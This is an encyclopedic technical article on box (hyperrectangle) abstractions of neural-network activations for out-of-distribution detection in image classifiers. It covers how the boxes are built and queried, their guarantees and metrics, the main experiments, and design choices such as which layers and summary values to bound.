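# Hyperrectangle abstractions of neural network feature spaces for defining in-distribution regions

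## Boxes around a network's internal activations

A hyperrectangle abstraction of a neural network's feature space is a set of boxes around the internal values that the network produced for familiar inputs. Each box has a lower and an upper limit for each value. A monitoring program compares the values that the network produces for a new input with these limits. If they all fall inside one of the boxes, the program treats the input as familiar; otherwise it issues a warning. The technique is one of several for out-of-distribution detection, which aims to recognise inputs that differ from a network's training data. Researchers have tried it mainly on image classifiers, often for use in automated driving.

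An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The boundary between the two is hard to draw exactly because the distribution is known only through samples, such as a collection of photographs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) concede in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that machine learning defines the concept ambiguously. The boxes serve as a practical approximation of this boundary.

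### From an input to a feature vector

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and turns it into a new list. Every entry in the new list comes from one neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward.

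A designer picks one or more of the network's layers to monitor, usually close to the output. The list of activations in those layers is the input's feature vector. For some of its experiments, *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses a digit-recognition network whose last hidden layer has 40 neurons, so that layer maps each image to a point in a 40-dimensional space. Some later methods put summaries of activations into the vector, such as the largest value that a group of neurons reaches anywhere in the image.

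The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and the prediction is the class whose neuron has the largest value. A network trained only on the ten digits therefore assigns a digit even to a picture of a shoe. Most classifiers also apply the softmax function, which converts the final values into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people tend to read the largest of these as the network's confidence. But softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, and ordinary training does nothing to lower the largest probability for inputs that belong to none of them. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed in 10,000 images of clothing. About 4,000 of them received a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. A rule that rejects every prediction below 0.95 would have accepted all of these, so box methods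 use the activations that lead to the prediction instead.

### Boxes, tight boxes and unions

For feature vectors with $d$ entries, a box is a product of $d$ intervals,

$$B = [l_1, u_1] \times [l_2, u_2] \times \dots \times [l_d, u_d],$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper bounds of coordinate $i$. A vector lies in the box if each of its entries lies in the matching interval. Storing a box takes $2d$ numbers, however many training inputs went into it. The tight box around a set of vectors is the smallest box that contains them all: $l_i$ is the lowest value of coordinate $i$ in the set, and $u_i$ the highest.

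Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with five vectors, (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). The first coordinate runs from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0, so the tight box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. Three of the points are at the upper left and two at the lower right, with none in between. Splitting them into these two groups gives two much smaller boxes, [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. A union of boxes is the set of vectors that lie in at least one of them. The accepted region is the union that a monitor uses for its verdict. In classifiers, it usually consists only of the boxes for the class that the network has just predicted.

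A box around a finite set of points also contains infinitely many other points. In program analysis, replacing a complicated set with a simpler one that is certain to include it is called over-approximation. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the interval version in 1976, in *Static Determination of Dynamic Properties of Programs*, to bound the values that a program's variables can take at runtime. Henzinger and colleagues credit that work for their boxes.

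A tight box gives a weaker guarantee than the interval analysis it is borrowed from, which covers every possible run of a program. The box is guaranteed to cover only the feature vectors in the sample used to build it, so it may well reject the next ordinary input because one activation is slightly higher than any in the sample. Designers often widen the box by a margin for this reason.

### What lying inside a box means

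If a feature vector lies inside a tight box, then each of its coordinates, taken alone, falls within the range that the training inputs behind that box covered. That is the whole of the claim. (With a margin, even this holds only up to the width of the margin.)

An activation vector can lie inside a box even if no training input produced a similar combination of values. In the five-point example, the single large box contains (0.9, 0.9) because each value is ordinary on its own, although no training point is near the pair. The two smaller boxes exclude it. Membership also does not make an input probable, since a box carries no information about density. A point surrounded by training points and a point in an empty corner both count as inside.

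Membership in a box is also not, by itself, evidence that the network's answer is right. In another toy network from Wu and colleagues, four correctly classified inputs of class 1 produce the vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). Two inputs of class 2, which the network wrongly assigns to class 1, produce (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). One tight box around the four correct vectors also contains the two misclassified ones, because they lie in the gap between the first pair and the second. A separate tight box around each pair excludes them.

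A vector outside a tight box, by contrast, has at least one coordinate that is higher or lower than in any vector used to build the box. Henzinger and colleagues note that only exclusion from a box is conclusive, and they suggest running a second detection method in parallel to catch novelties that land inside.

### The assumption behind the method

Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume that, in a trained network, layers close to the output carry high-level information, and that their activations are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. The method needs such an assumption because geometry alone gives no reason to expect the activations for an image of a shoe to fall outside the boxes for digits.

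The evidence that features form compact clusters is decent for known classes. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and projected several kinds of feature vector onto a plane. In each projection, the images formed compact clusters that matched the class labels. Two-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional space can mislead, but this pattern is expected, since the network was trained to tell these classes apart.

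Training does not push the network to keep unknown classes away from the known ones, because a network trained on digits, for example, never receives a shoe. Yahiaoui and colleagues hypothesize that OOD inputs tend to fall farther from the typical region, but this has to be tested experimentally on each data set. One reason to doubt it is that layers near the output may discard whatever the task does not require. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) found this in a network from the carmaker Audi that computes a vehicle's next waypoint. They trained a small classifier to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes from the late layers, and it did little better than chance. If an input is unusual only in a respect that the late layers have dropped, its feature vector can look normal.

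### From on/off patterns to ranges

Boolean abstraction, the direct forerunner of the boxes, records less about each neuron. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded only whether each ReLU neuron in a late layer was on (above zero) or off, so a layer of 40 neurons yields a string of 40 bits. For each class, they stored the strings of all correctly classified training images. In operation, the monitor warned when a new image produced a string that had not been stored. To make the monitor less strict, they could also accept strings that differed from a stored one in up to a chosen number of bits.

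Boolean abstraction records which neurons are on together but not how strongly they activate, while a single box bounds each neuron's activation but doesn't record which combinations occurred. Suppose that in training either neuron 1 or neuron 2 was on, but never both. The Boolean store flags an input that switches on both. The tight box around the same data spans zero to the maximum in each coordinate, so it accepts the input. If neuron 1 alone fires at ten times its highest training value, the box rejects the input, but the Boolean store accepts it because the on/off pattern appeared in training.

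Two papers introduced ranges the following year, independently according to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues. The Audi study aimed to prove properties of a network and used the observed range of each neuron as an assumption in the proof. If a neuron's values in training lay between −0.1 and 0.6, the proof covered that interval, and a monitor had to check in operation that the neuron stayed within it. *Outside the Box* aimed to detect unknown classes and introduced the union of several boxes per class. It also gave practical reasons for replacing Boolean abstraction with ranges. Boolean abstraction is specific to ReLU, whereas a range suits any activation function, and an attempt to build the Boolean store for a layer of 84 neurons exhausted 8 gigabytes of memory.

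In the newest version of the method, Yahiaoui and colleagues describe boxes as a middle ground between two better-known families of detector. Mahalanobis methods summarise each class by a mean and a shared covariance, which amounts to drawing ellipsoids of the same shape. Nearest-neighbour methods store training vectors and measure the distance from a new vector to the closest one. A union of boxes follows the data more closely than one ellipsoid per class, without storing the training vectors.

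### What a rejected input may be

A warning shows that the feature vector lies outside every box, but not why. The input may belong to a class that the network never learned, so the prediction must be wrong. It may show a known class under changed conditions, such as sensor noise or an unfamiliar setting. This is a distribution shift, and the prediction may still be right. It may be an ordinary input that the network has misclassified; researchers treat detecting such errors as a separate task, called failure prediction. Or it may be a rare but correctly classified member of a known class, with features slightly outside the range of the training sample.

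The last kind can make up most of the warnings. In the 2018 experiments with on/off patterns, Cheng and colleagues ran their MNIST monitor on validation images, which included no shift and no unknown class. In its strictest setting, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and the network had misclassified only 10.70% of those. A warning was still informative, because the network's error rate over all validation images was 1.19%. When the monitor tolerated a difference of two bits, it flagged 0.6% of the images, and the share of errors among them rose to 31.66%. But it also missed more errors. These figures imply that the strict monitor flagged about 69% of all the network's errors, and the tolerant one about 16%.

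Which of the four causes matters depends on the user. A development team may welcome repeated warnings about shifted or rare inputs as a sign that it needs more training data, but those warnings are less useful to a driver.

### Measuring the errors

A false alarm is an ID input that the monitor rejects, and a missed novelty is an OOD input that it accepts. A misclassified ID image that triggers a warning therefore counts as a false alarm, even though the warning may be useful. The acceptance rate is the share of new ID inputs that fall inside the accepted region; the rest are false alarms. Larger boxes produce fewer false alarms but more missed novelties, so both rates are needed to judge a monitor.

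Comparing detectors across all possible settings requires a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Yahiaoui and colleagues derive two such scores from the boxes. The exceedance count is the number of coordinates that lie outside a box, and the exceedance distance is the sum of the amounts by which those coordinates lie outside it. Each score is the lowest value over the boxes of the predicted class. For the vector (0.3, 0.9) and the two small boxes from the five-point example, the first box gives a count of 1 and a distance of 0.1, and the second gives a count of 2 and a distance of 0.9. The scores are therefore 1 and 0.1.

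Two measures dominate the literature:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ID input. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1. If four ID inputs score 0, 0, 1 and 3, and two OOD inputs score 2 and 5, the OOD input is higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.875.
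- FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many OOD inputs. One of Yahiaoui and colleagues' scores reached an AUROC of 94.47% on a CIFAR-10 test but had an FPR95 of 20.02%. That test used far-OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits or textures, which differ plainly from the training classes. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes; for CIFAR-10, they include photographs from the related CIFAR-100 dataset.

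Papers define "positive" differently, so anyone comparing their results has to check which definition each one uses. Henzinger and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues after them, call a rejected input positive, so their false positives are false alarms. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call ID inputs positive, so a false positive is a missed novelty. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows that usage. AUROC is the same under both definitions, provided that the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels, because it compares the same pairs of ID and OOD inputs. FPR95 changes, because with OOD as the positive class it becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it detects 95% of the outliers. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation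 for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that use each definition and notes that they cite one another and switch between the two without saying so. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines FPR95 as the proportion of OOD samples taken for ID, but then describes it as a guide to the model's "propensity for false alarms", although an accepted input raises no alarm.

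*Outside the Box* counts a rejected input as a true positive whenever its predicted class was wrong. As Wu and colleagues note, this includes misclassified images of known classes as well as novel inputs, so the detection figures in *Outside the Box* combine two of the four causes of a warning.

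## Building and querying a union of boxes

Designers build a box monitor after the network is trained, without changing its weights. The procedure in *Outside the Box* needs the trained network, a set of labelled inputs and a parameter that controls how finely to divide the data. These inputs are normally the network's training data, although Henzinger and colleagues note that another set would also work.

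### Building the boxes

For a single monitored layer, the construction has four steps:

1. Run each labelled input through the network, and record its feature vector and the class that the network predicts.
2. Discard the inputs that the network has misclassified, and group the remaining vectors by class.
3. Divide the vectors of each class into clusters of nearby points.
4. Draw the tight box around each cluster, from the lowest and highest value of every coordinate.

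The result is a separate list of boxes for each class.

Henzinger and colleagues do not consider it crucial to discard misclassified inputs, but their experiments suggested that doing so reduces missed novelties. A likely reason is that a tight box depends only on extreme values. If the network mistakes an image of a handwritten 4 for a 9, its activations for that image probably resemble those for a 9. Including the image with the 4s could stretch a box far toward the 9s.

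They cluster the points with k-means, which places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. Because k must be fixed in advance, their program tries increasing values and stops when the relative improvement in the sum of squared distances falls below a threshold, the parameter mentioned above.

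Clustering is optional, but Henzinger and colleagues found that it can improve precision substantially, because the vectors of one class often cover several separate regions. Without clustering, each class gets one box. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes an even simpler monitor, with one interval per neuron for the whole training set. Yahiaoui and colleagues (2026) also divide the images by class and cluster and draw a tight box around each cluster, but they use one set of features for the clustering and another for the boxes.

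### A two-class example

*Outside the Box* illustrates the procedure with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, one for each class. The weights appear in the slides that Henzinger and colleagues prepared for their conference talk. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$, the hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, -0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2),$$

and the outputs for the two classes, here called A and B, are

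$$o_A = 1.1h_1 + 0.2h_2, \qquad o_B = 0.1h_1 + 0.8h_2.$$

The feature vector is $(h_1, h_2)$, and the network predicts the class with the larger output. For example, the input (0.5, 0.6) gives $h_1 = -0.1 + 0.48 = 0.38$ and $h_2 = 0.15 + 0.36 = 0.51$. The outputs are 0.52 for A and 0.446 for B, so the network predicts A.

The training set contains four inputs of class A and five of class B, and the network classifies all nine correctly. Their feature vectors are:

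- Class A: (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48)
- Class B: (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39)

With one cluster per class, step 4 gives each class one box. In class A, the first coordinate runs from 0.3 to 0.52 and the second from 0.45 to 0.51, so the box is [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The box for class B is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39].

A single box around all nine vectors, regardless of class, would have about seven times the combined area of these two.

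### Querying the boxes

At run time, the monitor takes the predicted class and the feature vector from the same pass through the network. It then checks only the boxes of the predicted class and accepts the prediction as soon as it finds one that contains the vector. If none does, it rejects the input, and the system issues a warning instead of a class. When Henzinger and colleagues monitor several layers, they build a separate union of boxes for each layer and accept an input only if every layer accepts it.

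The table shows four queries to the example network. The first and third come from the slides, and the other two were calculated with the same weights.

| Input | Feature vector | Output for A | Output for B | Box checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.51) | 0.652 | 0.458 | A | Accept |
| (0.5, 0.61) | (0.388, 0.516) | 0.530 | 0.452 | A | Reject |
| (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.24) | 0.268 | 0.212 | A | Reject |
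| (0.62, 0.53) | (0.3, 0.504) | 0.431 | 0.433 | B | Reject |

The vector (0.5, 0.51) lies on the upper edge of box A, so it counts as inside. The vector (0.2, 0.24) is well outside because both its coordinates are too low.

The input (0.5, 0.61) is almost identical to the training input (0.5, 0.6), and the network assigns both to class A by a similar lead. But the training input set the upper bound of 0.51 for the second feature coordinate, and the new input exceeds it by 0.006. The monitor rejects the new input just as it rejects (0.2, 0.24), because its yes-or-no test ignores how far an input falls outside the box, though adding a small margin to the box would admit the new input.

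The last input shows why the predicted class matters. Its vector lies inside box A, but the output for B is larger by 0.0024, so the monitor checks only box B and rejects the input. Such cases are rare in this network because it predicts A whenever $h_1 > 0.6h_2$, which holds in all but a tiny corner of box A. Checking only the predicted class's box can be more useful with real images. In one plot of MNIST images, Henzinger and colleagues point to three images of an unknown digit that appear inside a box of one known class. Even if these images also lie inside the full high-dimensional box, the monitor rejects them if the network predicts the other known class.

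The rule also makes the verdict depend on close calls between two classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues argue that a single predicted class is an unreliable guide when the network is uncertain. As an alternative, they compute the anomaly score for every class and average the scores, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Agg}(x) = \sum_{k} p_k(x)\, \mathrm{AS}(x, k).$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$, and $\mathrm{AS}(x, k)$ is the exceedance count or distance for the boxes of that class. For the last input in the table, the exceedance count is 0 for class A and 2 for class B. Softmax gives each class a probability of almost exactly one half, so the averaged score is about 1. A score based on the predicted class alone would be 2, but drop to 0 if the outputs shifted by a few thousandths in favour of A.

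### Time and memory

A program builds the tightest box around $m$ vectors with $d$ coordinates by comparing each of the $dm$ values with the lowest and highest found so far for its coordinate, which takes $O(dm)$ time. Checking one vector against one box takes at most $2d$ comparisons, or $O(d)$ time, and often fewer, because the program can stop at the first coordinate out of range. If a class has $k$ boxes, checking a vector against all of them takes at most $2dk$ comparisons, or $O(dk)$ time.

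A box takes little memory to store, since it has only $2d$ bounds. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues monitored 283 neurons, so one box per monitored layer takes 566 numbers in total. Storing those neurons' values for all 60,000 training images, as a nearest-neighbour method might, would take about 17 million numbers.

The bounds can also grow one vector at a time, without storing earlier vectors, but the k-means clustering in *Outside the Box* needs all the vectors of a class at once. Henzinger and colleagues suggest replacing it with an online algorithm, which updates the clusters as data arrive. In their slides, they call clustering the current bottleneck for larger networks and data sets. For classes with many boxes, they propose a hierarchy that would let the monitor find the relevant box without checking every one.

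### The guarantee for training inputs

The monitor never rejects an input used to build its boxes, which Henzinger and colleagues state as a proposition. Suppose such an input has class $y$ and feature vector $v$. The bounds of its cluster's box are the minimum and maximum of each coordinate over a set that includes $v$, so $l_i \le v_i \le u_i$ for every coordinate $i$. When the network receives the same input again, it computes the same vector and again predicts $y$, since step 2 kept only correctly classified inputs. The monitor therefore searches the boxes of class $y$, and one of them contains $v$.

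The guarantee does not cover training inputs that the network misclassified. If the network classifies an image of a 4 as a 9, step 2 discards the image. If the network later receives the same image again, the monitor compares it with the boxes for 9, which may or may not contain it. The networks in the 2019 experiment misclassified 1% to 2% of their training images.

The proposition does not cover new inputs. It holds for any training set and any clustering, however poor. If every cluster contained one vector, each box would be a single point, and the monitor would still accept every input used to build it but reject almost every other input.

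Henzinger and colleagues call the boxes converged if no further input from a known class would enlarge them. A monitor with converged boxes accepts every correct prediction, so a rejection proves that the prediction is wrong. This is logically sound, but the condition assumes nearly everything that the result concludes, because converged boxes already contain the vectors of all inputs from the known classes. That includes inputs nobody has collected, so no finite sample can confirm that the boxes have converged.

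More data brings the boxes closer to this state. A new vector can widen a box but never shrink it, so the acceptance rate cannot fall as long as the clusters stay the same. If the designer reclusters the larger data set, however, several small boxes may replace a large one, and some previously accepted vectors may fall outside them. Henzinger and colleagues also use false alarms to diagnose problems. If the vector that triggered the alarm lies just outside a box, they consider the box too tight and suggest enlarging it. If it lies far outside, they conclude that the training data lacked inputs of that kind.

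Cheng and colleagues made a similar claim for on/off patterns in 2018, arguing that their monitor's warnings are always genuine and that this should make the monitor easier to certify for safety than a statistical detector. But a warning is genuine only in the sense that the input's pattern matches no stored pattern. In their MNIST tests, the network had classified most of the flagged images correctly.

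### The 2019 experiment

To imitate unknown classes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on only the first $k$ of a data set's $n$ classes, with $k$ ranging from 2 to $n - 1$. They built the boxes from the same training images and tested each monitored network on images of all $n$ classes. On MNIST, about 80% of the test images were novel for a network trained on two digits, and about 10% for one trained on nine.

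The experiment used four data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The two network designs came from the 2018 work on on/off patterns. The experiment monitored the last four layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the last five on Fashion-MNIST, and a single layer of 84 neurons on GTSRB. The pseudocode, however, covers only one layer, and Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the original method as limited to one.

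They compared the boxes with two other methods:

- **Softmax thresholds.** This method rejects a prediction if its softmax probability is below a fixed threshold, here 0.9 or 0.99. With two known classes the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so they rescaled the thresholds to the possible range, and 0.9 became 0.95. As they point out, the method is itself a kind of box monitor on the output layer. It bounds the predicted class's probability from below and leaves all other coordinates free.
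- **Boolean abstraction.** They could run this only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the last hidden layer has 40 neurons.

*Outside the Box* presents the detection results as stacked bars, without a table of rates. According to Henzinger and colleagues, the softmax thresholds performed poorly when the network knew few classes, even after rescaling. A plot of the softmax outputs for three known kinds of clothing suggests why. The network gave most images of an unknown kind a probability near 0 for at least one of the three classes, as it did for familiar images. It assigned many of the unknown images to a single class with nearly full confidence, so a threshold cannot separate them from familiar ones.

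To simulate convergence, they built a second set of boxes from the training images plus the test images of the known classes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because the guarantee for training inputs then covered those test images too. The more informative result is that detection often hardly changed, even though the extra images could have widened the boxes enough to include many of the novel inputs.

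The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to converge sufficiently, so Henzinger and colleagues used a coarser clustering threshold and enlarged each box by 10%. They reported results for at most 20 known signs, citing lack of space. The experiment therefore supports the unmodified procedure mainly for small images with thousands of examples per class.

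They measured running times on a laptop with four processor cores:

| Data set | Clustering (s) | Drawing the boxes (s) | Checking all test images (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 158.8 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 198.1 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 168.1 | 15.2 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB | 6.1 | 1.32 | 9.2 |

Checking an image took between 0.2 and 0.7 milliseconds. The text of the paper gives 8 seconds for building the MNIST boxes and 2 seconds for checking 10,000 test images, compared with 48 and 17 seconds for Boolean abstraction. The boxes were faster to check even though they covered four layers and Boolean abstraction covered one. The building time is misleading, however, because the 8 seconds leave out the clustering. With clustering included, building took about 166 seconds, more than three times as long as for Boolean abstraction. The boxes need to be built only once, unless the monitor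 has to learn new classes in operation.

### Two early follow-ups

A second study by the same group, *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020), examined such a changing setting. It started with networks trained on about half the classes. Whenever the monitor issued a warning, a simulated expert supplied the correct label, and the network was retrained once enough examples of a new class had accumulated. The main measure was precision, the share of warnings that were correct.

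The boxes had lower precision than a softmax threshold of 0.9 on three data sets, with 60% against 71% on MNIST, 54% against 70% on Fashion-MNIST and 70% against 75% on the traffic signs. Their precision was slightly higher than the threshold's on EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits, at 71% against 69%. Precision does not count missed novelties, so these figures do not contradict the 2019 results, but they show that many of the boxes' warnings were false.

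Lukina and colleagues proposed to keep the clusters but replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. For a cluster with centre $c$ and a surrounding box of radius $r_i$ in coordinate $i$, the distance of a vector $p$ is

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}.$$

The monitor takes the smallest distance to any cluster of the predicted class and warns if that distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and rises if too many warnings are false, which in effect enlarges the boxes of that class during operation. This version had the highest precision on every data set except the traffic signs, and reached 81% on MNIST.

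An outside group, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), reported much worse results in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They tested a box monitor on three pairings of familiar and novel images drawn from CIFAR-10 and from German and Belgian traffic signs. The monitor missed only 9% to 16% of the novel images but rejected 61% to 79% of the familiar ones. These figures are weak evidence against the 2019 procedure because Ferreira and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions before drawing the boxes. They attribute this step to *Outside the Box*, but Henzinger and colleagues used two-dimensional projections only for illustration and built the boxes from all the neurons in the monitored layers.

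## Choosing which layers and values to bound

Before clustering, a designer must decide which numbers go into the feature vector. Published methods give limited guidance. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues say that most monitors are generic and do not specify which layer is appropriate.

### Early and late layers

The first layers of an image network respond to small patches of the image, and therefore to edges, colours and fine textures. Neurons in later layers depend on larger parts of the image, and training shapes their values to suit the task. According to Yahiaoui and colleagues, two images are close in an early layer if their raw pixels are similar, and close in a late layer of a classifier if the network treats them alike when classifying them. Boxes on early layers therefore mainly restrict what the patches look like, while boxes on late layers restrict the features that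 decide the class.

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the layers of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, after training it on CIFAR-10. Instead of using boxes, they condensed each layer's activations into a single number, called the energy, and measured how well it separated ID from OOD images. No layer was best for every kind of OOD input. Late layers tended to be best for images of new classes, while early layers were good candidates for CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or similar damage.

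Guglielmo and Masana used hindsight to pick the best hidden layer for each OOD data set, and reached an average AUROC of 90.25% on near-OOD and 96.00% on far-OOD images, compared with 87.58% and 91.21% for the output layer. A designer can't choose a layer this way, because they don't know in advance which OOD inputs will arrive. Guglielmo and Masana also tried three ways of combining the energies of all layers without hindsight, but every average was lower than that of the output layer alone.

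They also used hindsight to decide whether low or high energy indicated an OOD image, because OOD images had lower energy than ID images in some of the best layers and higher energy in others. A box bounds each coordinate on both sides, so its designer does not have to know the direction.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, supports using the last layer more clearly. It tested seven kinds of image model with ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as the in-distribution data. The final layer was the best single layer for most models. Averaging its score with those of a few earlier layers helped some models, above all CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The largest gains came from combining three to six well-chosen layers, while adding more tended to introduce redundancy or noise. The best combination also varied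 with the data set.

These results may understate how useful the early layers are. Meza De la Jara and colleagues scored each layer by feeding its output into the model's final classification or projection step, which was trained only on the last layer's output. Boxes don't need this step because they compare each layer's output with that layer's own values on the training data. Still, both studies suggest starting with late layers and adding earlier ones sparingly.

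### Separate monitors or one long vector

Henzinger and colleagues built a separate monitor for each layer. An alternative is to join the layers' activations into one vector and draw boxes around the joined vectors. With one tight box per class, the two methods give the same results, because a joined vector lies in the joint box exactly when each part lies in its own layer's box.

Monitoring each layer separately and bounding the layers' joined vectors give different results once a class has several boxes. Suppose a class contains two kinds of image, one with low values in both monitored layers and the other with high values in both. Each separate monitor then has a low box and a high box. Together the monitors accept an input that is low in one layer and high in the other, although no training image had that combination. Boxes around the joined vectors exclude it if the clustering separates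 the two groups. With $k$ boxes in each of $L$ layers, separate monitors allow up to $k^L$ combinations, whereas clustering the joined vectors into $k$ boxes allows only $k$.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the joined vector is more precise, but they argue that the hierarchical structure of a network makes dependencies between layers less important. They also keep the layers separate for a practical reason. Joining layers adds dimensions, and distances between points tend to become similar in high dimensions, which gives a clustering algorithm such as k-means less information for grouping them. Separate monitors let the algorithm cluster one layer at a time. Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), by Yahiaoui and colleagues, joins the layers but clusters the images by a different set of features.

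Henzinger and colleagues tested separate monitors on the last three hidden layers of their MNIST networks, using each layer alone, each pair, and all three together. Adding a layer can never remove a warning, since every layer has to accept the input, and most of the extra warnings were correct. The last hidden layer alone was sufficient for networks trained on many digits, but no single layer matched the combination for networks trained on only a few. This is probably because separating two digits takes few features, so the last hidden layer can discard more information.

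### Values before and after ReLU

A monitor can record a neuron's value before or after the activation function. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so values recorded after it don't show whether the input was slightly or strongly negative.

The two-class network from the previous section shows the effect. At the first hidden neuron, the five training inputs of class B produce sums of 0.02, 0.04, −0.06, −0.08 and −0.02. The neuron's range is [−0.08, 0.04] before ReLU and [0, 0.04] after it. A new input, (1.2, 0), produces sums of −0.24 and 0.36, and the network assigns it to class B. After ReLU, its feature vector is (0, 0.36), which lies inside the box for B. Before ReLU, the first value is 0.16 below the lower bound, so the monitor rejects the input.

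For the same clusters, a tight box on the values before ReLU is always at least as strict as a tight box on the values after it. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so a value within the training range before ReLU is also within the training range after it. Bounding the values before ReLU can therefore only add rejections, some correct and some false alarms.

In a plain chain of layers, the difference between sums of −0.08 and −0.24 cannot affect the prediction, because the next layer receives zero in both cases. This is an argument against using the extra information, but an unusually negative sum may still be a sign of an unfamiliar input, which a monitor is supposed to detect. The worked example in *Outside the Box* bounds values after ReLU, while Yahiaoui and colleagues use the values before it for the intermediate layers.

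The earlier values can also help choose neurons. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that keeps, for each class, only the neurons whose sum was always positive or always negative in training. It bounds each of these on one side and warns if too many cross their bounds. Henzinger and colleagues agree that typically only some of a layer's neurons are relevant to a given class, but they bound them all and leave the selection to later work.

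### Summaries for convolutional layers

A convolutional layer has several small sets of weights and applies each set to every patch of its input. Each set produces a grid of values, called a channel, which records how strongly each patch matches one pattern. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 values for every image.

Yahiaoui and colleagues give two reasons not to bound each of these values separately. The vector would have too many dimensions, and it would be too sensitive to where things are in the image. If a wheel appears on the left in the training images and on the right in a new one, the same channel responds at different positions, so a monitor with separate bounds for each position could reject the new image because of the shift alone. Collecting training images with wheels at every position would fix this, but it would also widen the range at each one.

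BBAS instead describes each channel by three numbers. Let $A_c[h,w]$ be the value of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$ before ReLU, on a grid of $H \times W$ positions. The three summaries are

$$f_c = \frac{\text{number of positions with } A_c[h,w] > 0}{HW}, \qquad m_c = \min_{h,w} A_c[h,w], \qquad M_c = \max_{h,w} A_c[h,w].$$

The activation fraction $f_c$ is the share of positions at which the channel is active, and the other two are the channel's lowest and highest values. The layer in the example above would need 192 numbers instead of 65,536.

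The minima of all channels in a layer form a vector $\mathbf{m}$, and the maxima form a vector $\mathbf{M}$. BBAS divides each vector by its Euclidean length plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It leaves the fractions unchanged because they already lie between 0 and 1. The complete feature vector concatenates these summaries for all monitored convolutional layers with the activations of the penultimate layer, which are also divided by their Euclidean length.

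For example, a layer with two channels on a 2 × 2 grid might have the values 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 in the first channel and 1.5, −0.75, −0.2 and −0.3 in the second. The fractions of positive values are 0.5 and 0.25. The minima (−1, −0.75) have length 1.25 and the maxima (2, 1.5) have length 2.5, so scaling each to unit length gives (−0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). Rearranging the four positions changes none of these numbers. This makes the monitor tolerant of shifts, but a layer's summaries do not record whether its patterns were sensibly arranged.

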